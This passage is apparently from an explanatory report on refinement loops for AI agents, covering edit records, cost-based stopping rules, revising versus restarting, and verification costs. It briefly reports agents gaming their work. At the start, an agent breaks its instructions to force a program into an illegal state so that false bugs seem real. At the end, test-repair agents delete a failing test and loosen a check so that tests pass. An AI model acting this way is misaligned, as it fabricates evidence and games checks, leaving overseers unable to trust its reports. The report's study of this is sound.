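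The new evidence also has to be genuine. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than their usual Claude Opus 4.8, 39 false bugs reached the stage where the agent tries to reproduce them. The agent failed to reproduce 33 and dropped them. For the other six, it broke its instructions and forced the running program into an illegal state, which made these bugs seem real.

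### A fresh reading with a permanent record

A loop can combine fresh diagnosis with a history by recording what it did and what happened, and leaving out its theories about why. Each round would begin with a new session that reads the incumbent and its latest traces, then writes a diagnosis and a prediction. Only after that would the session open the record, to check whether the loop has already tried the same edit on the same version. After the test, ordinary software would add a line to the record without changing the old ones. For the expenses loop, the record might look like this:

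| Round | Starting prompt | Edit | Predicted effect | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (12 of 20) | Add "Check your addition twice" | Fixes the 6 folders with low totals | Fixed 0, broke 0, rejected |
| 2 | A (12 of 20) | Change to "Open every file in the folder, whatever its format" | Fixes the same 6 folders | Fixed 6, broke 2, accepted as B |
| 3 | B (16 of 20) | Change to "Open every CSV and Excel file" | Fixes the 2 folders with backup copies | Fixed 2, broke 0, accepted as C |

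The first line is enough to stop a later session from retrying the addition rule on prompt A. It is also evidence against the diagnosis behind that rule, which predicted six repairs when none occurred. The session can learn this without reading the original argument, which might have persuaded it. The second line shows which folders to examine next, even though the score went up.

Some existing systems keep similar records. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) describes a loop that improves the software behind a benchmark. Its model reads the latest scores, failure analyses and rejection logs, and supports each new proposal with evidence, an expected change in the score and a rollback plan. Cai and colleagues mention AHE, which records the fixes and regressions it expects from an edit so that it can check them later and undo the edit if necessary. Neither system, as described, requires the model to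 diagnose the failures before it reads the history.

A permanent record can still mislead. A lucky pass can look like a real repair, so each entry should include the number of attempts. An entry's wording can also carry an old diagnosis into later rounds. For example, "tried to fix the agent's arithmetic" assumes that the arithmetic was at fault, while "added 'Check your addition twice'" only describes the edit. The record also grows every round, so a long-running loop will need a way to search it instead of loading it all into the context.

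No study has isolated the effect of fresh diagnosis. Every diagnosis in Amrollahi and colleagues' loop was fresh, and every version of SkillPlumber in Tan and colleagues' tests kept its session open, so neither study compared the two. The *Meta-Harness* comparison changed what the record contained. Jiang and colleagues' partial restarts come closer because they deleted the conversation and kept the draft, but their models received a complete list of violations and didn't have to diagnose anything. The four-attempt SWE-bench runs showed no detectable effect from the type of feedback, but none of that feedback included earlier diagnoses. There is therefore better evidence for the separate benefits of raw traces, a second model and a record of past edits than for the claim that a model diagnoses failures more accurately when it hasn't seen its earlier explanations.

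## When is another round worth its cost?

Whether a loop diagnoses its failures afresh or works from a record, every round uses tokens, computing time and sometimes a person's attention. Another round is worth running if its expected benefit exceeds its cost in the same units:

$$N \times v \times g > c_{\text{edit}} + c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{judge}}.$$

Here $g$ is the expected gain in the share of tasks the agent gets right, $N$ is the number of future tasks that will use the artifact, and $v$ is the value of getting one more of them right. The costs are for diagnosing and editing, running the candidate, and judging the results.

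Suppose a correct total from the expenses agent is worth $0.50 more than a wrong one. The next round costs $2.50, mostly for running the twenty folders, and the developer expects it to raise accuracy by 2 percentage points. With 1,000 folders left to process, that gain is worth $10, so the round is worth running. With 200 folders left, it is worth only $2, so the loop should stop.

The rule excludes both the resources already used and the average gain so far. When Huang and colleagues doubled the time budget in *Evo-Bench* from 24 to 48 hours, Qwen3.7-Max's best validation score rose steadily throughout, while GLM-5.2's climbed steeply until 36 hours and then levelled off. At 36 hours, both models had a good average gain per hour, but only Qwen3.7-Max still had much to gain in validation score.

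A loop that estimates the gain $g$ from its own scores on a small selection set tends to overestimate it and run too long, because luck inflates those scores.

### Weitzman's rule

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when to stop a search when each step has a cost. His searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes and knows the odds of each reward and the cost of opening each box. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward, much as a loop returns its best candidate.

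Each box has a reservation price $z$. If Pandora already holds a reward of exactly $z$, opening the box and then stopping would neither gain nor lose anything on average. If the reward $x$ arrives without delay, $z$ solves

$$c = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x - z,\ 0)\big],$$

where $c$ is the cost of opening the box. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

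Suppose a complete restart of the expenses loop costs $6 and produces a prompt that has a 50% chance of scoring 12 out of 20, a 30% chance of scoring 16 and a 20% chance of scoring 18. With 400 future folders, each extra point is worth $10. The reservation price is then a score of 15.6, so the developer should restart after a 12 but stop at 16. After a 16, another restart costs $6 but gains only $4 on average, because it has a 20% chance of adding two points.

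If the odds are known and stay the same, a sixth restart after five bad ones is worth as much as the first, although a patience rule might already have ended the search.

Weitzman's rule can also put a gamble ahead of a safer choice. In his example, one project costs 15 and yields 100 or 55 with equal probability. Another costs 20 and yields 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Leaving out the time delays in the original, the first project is worth much more on its own, 62.5 compared with 28. But the gamble has the higher reservation price, 140 compared with 70, so Pandora should try it first. Doing so is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for the reverse order, because an early win saves the cost of the safe project. Similarly, a loop that can always return to its incumbent may do better to test a bold rewrite before a safe adjustment.

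The rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Weitzman warned that without this assumption the best strategy could become very complicated. Independent restarts fit the assumption well if the odds are known, but revisions don't, because each one changes the starting point for the next.

In the company-reports example, adding the brevity rule to the citation prompt lowers the score from 13 to 11, and adding the priority clause then raises it to 16. Suppose each round costs as much as one point is worth. A stopping rule based only on the next round would end the loop at 13, even though the two rounds together gain three points and cost the equivalent of two. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) analyses boxes that Pandora must open in a fixed order, with each box's odds depending on the one before. Its reservation value takes later boxes into account. To use it, a developer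 would need to know how each revision changes the odds for the next, which is hard to estimate before the loop has run.

A searcher making independent attempts can learn the odds of success along the way. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. Repeated failures matter when the searcher is learning, because they lower the estimated odds of success.

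*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its method updates an optimistic estimate of the reservation price after each answer and stops once the best answer's score exceeds that estimate. On two sets of chatbot prompts, the method matched the quality of a fixed number of attempts while using 15% to 35% fewer attempts. A learned scoring model judged the quality. Every answer was a fresh attempt, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for revisions.

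### Revising or restarting

Suppose an agent solves a task on its first attempt 30% of the time, and a reliable checker recognises a right answer. The agent can make three attempts in total:

| Plan | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent attempts | $1 - 0.7^3$ | 65.7% |
| One attempt and two revisions, each with a 15% chance of repair | $1 - 0.7 \times 0.85^2$ | 49.4% |
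| One attempt and two revisions, each with a 40% chance of repair | $1 - 0.7 \times 0.6^2$ | 74.8% |

If a restart has a 30% chance of success, a revision that costs the same is the better choice only if its chance is higher. When the costs differ, Weitzman's rule for options with the same reward is to pick the one with the highest chance of success per dollar. A revision with a 15% chance of success is therefore better than the restart if it costs less than half as much.

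The 65.7% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent has a 55% chance on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest. The average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds falls to 52.6%. After one failure, the task is more likely to be a hard one, and the chance that a second attempt succeeds drops to 21%. A fair comparison therefore measures both restarts and revisions on tasks the agent has already failed.

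In the program-speeding experiment by Merouani and colleagues, one long run of 25 proposals made the programs 2.58 times as fast, while the best of five runs with five proposals each reached 2.39. With 75 proposals in total, the long run reached 3.06 and the best of five shorter runs reached 3.13. Revising in one long run was better at first, perhaps because the model was learning from the compiler which changes were allowed. By 75 proposals the shorter runs had caught up, and they probably used fewer tokens because their conversations were shorter.

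### Comparisons at equal budget

Hu and Tang cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* for its finding that evolved harnesses don't consistently beat repeated attempts at equal budget. The study gave each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are the average results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

| Tasks solved (%) | No test results: the final answer | With test results: at least one attempt |
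|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all the tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness edited for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Independent attempts beat revisions when there were no test results, but revisions did better when there were. Given a first-attempt success rate of 67.6%, the figures in the right-hand column imply that a fresh attempt at a failed task succeeded about 14% of the time and a revision about 21%, if those chances stayed constant. Both are far below the first-attempt rate because the remaining tasks were harder.

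Extra attempts also helped little without a good way to choose the best answer. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 to ten attempts raised the score for independent sampling from 84.8% to 88.7% when test results were available. Without them, the model had to choose among its own answers, and the score fell from 74.7% to 73.6%.

Of the four methods that made five attempts, evolving one harness for all the tasks did worst in both columns. An evolved harness might still be worthwhile if it helped on later tasks. To test this, the researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose among them, and tested the chosen ones on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

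Many of the edits recorded facts about particular tasks, such as the correct way to count tokens in one dataset. The researchers also suggest that a shell tool and a basic prompt may be enough for most of the solvable tasks, which would leave little for a better harness to add. They tested only one evolution method and averaged two runs, so they could have missed small gains. The budgets didn't count the writing of harness edits, but counting it would only have made evolution look worse.

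### An edit that many tasks reuse

Finding a good edit is a one-time cost that can replace the recurring cost of making five attempts at every task. Suppose a refinement run costs $200, an attempt costs $0.10, and the refined prompt does as well in one attempt as the old prompt did in five. The refined prompt saves $0.40 per task, so the run pays for itself after 500 tasks.

The same $200 is wasted if the edit doesn't help on new tasks, however many there are. An edit can also make every later run more expensive. Xia and colleagues' unrestricted harness used more than twice as many tokens per attempt as the original. If an edit adds $0.05 to each attempt, the prompt in this example has to be used on about 571 tasks to recover the $200.

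A single long task can also provide enough reuse. In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games on which revising the harness worked better than repeated attempts, the agents wrote small programs for jobs like comparing two frames. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 such tools per game and ran them 132 times. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and ran them 197 times.

In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could edit only its memory files, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to match the symbols and cleared all six in 256. The study capped game actions, not tokens, so agents with tools may have used more compute than the others.

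### When checking costs more than editing

Running and judging a candidate can take far longer than writing it. In Merouani and colleagues' experiment, an average run lasted about nine minutes. Communication with the model took one to three minutes, while the compiler's checks and the test runs took 78.5% of the time.

Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) timed the steps on several benchmarks in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*. For four real software issues, generating a patch typically took 10 seconds, while the slower test suites took about 11 minutes. On short programming puzzles, generation took 3 to 8 seconds and the full tests took 0.3 seconds or less. A quick first check could therefore save a lot of time on the software issues, but skipping tests on the puzzles would save almost none.

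Their controller decides which step is worth its cost by tracking $b$, the probability that the current program is correct. If a correct program is worth $R$ and full verification costs $C$, then verifying now has an expected value of

$$bR - C.$$

Suppose a program has a probability $b = 0.5$ of being correct, a correct program is worth $R = 100$, and verification costs $C = 60$. Verifying now loses 10 on average. A quick test costs 2, and it passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. If the program passes, $b$ rises to 0.82 and verification is worth about 22. If it fails, $b$ drops to 0.11 and the agent can stop. Running the quick test first gives an expected gain of 10, including the cost of the test.

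The controller can also estimate the value of a revision with the equation for repeated self-correction. If $b = 0.2$ and a revision has a 15% chance of repairing a wrong program and a 5% chance of breaking a right one, the revision would raise the belief to 0.31. The agent then has to decide whether that increase justifies the revision.

Papamarkou and colleagues compared this controller with simpler rules, using six models and nine benchmarks. When verification cost less than about a tenth of the reward, verifying everything worked best. At moderate costs, running the public tests and verifying only the programs that passed was often enough. The controller did best when verification cost about as much as the reward or more. Planning several steps ahead beat planning one step ahead only where a revision had at least about a 15% chance of repairing a wrong program.

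The controller's advantage is less impressive at the highest costs. If $C$ is greater than $R$, verification gives a net loss even when the program is certainly correct, while an agent that stops without verifying neither gains nor loses anything more. The controller can therefore stop without verifying and beat a rule that verifies everything. The researchers tested it on three stored programs per task, so the results don't show how it would perform in a live loop.

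A loop can also accept a candidate without testing it. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) discusses a version of Weitzman's problem in which Pandora may take a box without opening it. Skipping the test can be sensible for a draft that a person will read anyway, but it is much riskier for a prompt that thousands of tasks will use.

### More candidates or better measurement

With a fixed budget for test runs, a developer can test many candidates on a few tasks each or a few candidates on many tasks. Hu and Tang's selection model helps to compare these options. The table divides 256 test runs in different ways, using the same task-level noise as in the earlier winner's-curse example ($v = 0.05$). It shows how far the winner's true quality exceeds the average candidate's:

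| Candidates × tasks | True quality varies by 5 points | True quality varies by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 128 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 × 64 | 4.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 8 × 32 | 5.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 16 × 16 | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 32 × 8 | 5.5 points | 1.0 point |

Testing more candidates is worthwhile when they differ a lot, even if the scores are noisy. When candidates are similar, the best split moves towards fewer candidates and more tasks. In both columns the totals change little between 8 and 16 candidates, so the developer doesn't need to find the exact best split.

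These figures leave out the budget used to write candidates. If writing each one uses as much as eight test runs, and the total budget stays the same, the best choice in the 5-point column becomes eight candidates with 24 tasks each.

The split that finds the best candidate can still greatly overstate that candidate's lead. With 16 candidates on 16 tasks, the winner's measured lead would average 13.2 points, more than twice its real lead of 5.9. The developer would need separate held-out tasks to measure how much the edit had helped.

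The table also shows the winner's lead over the other candidates, not over the incumbent. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the incumbent, a winner with a 5.9-point lead is 2.9 points better than the incumbent, but one with a 1.3-point lead is 1.7 points worse. In the second case, better proposals would help more than another round of testing.

Some systems test in stages. As Hu and Tang note, GEPA scores a proposal first on a small batch and then, if it passes, on the full validation set. This saves test runs on poor proposals, although a good one will sometimes fail on the small batch.

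### Rounds with nothing to test

Some rounds have almost no chance of success. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) studied agents that wrote browser tests for a business application, ran them and repaired the ones that failed. Over 126 days the system produced 300 reports covering ten families of test scenarios, three of which never converged.

Two of those three had only six reports each and no recorded retries. The third accounted for 113 reports in a row, 38% of the total, without producing a test that could run. The planning agent kept writing plausible scenarios, but the software couldn't extract any code from the coding agent's replies. The software treated this as one more retryable failure and tried again up to 16 times.

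A short run of failures would have been enough to suspect a software fault. If each report had a 30% chance of producing a usable test, ten failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. The system could also have checked for a test file before starting any repair, which takes almost no compute.

Every family that converged did so within seven retries, and Lee recommends a limit of six or seven. But the family that needed seven passed only because the agent deleted a failing test. In another family, the agent replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that accepted almost any value. Without those two families, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%. Their extra rounds made the test suite worse, so they would not have been worth running even if they were free.
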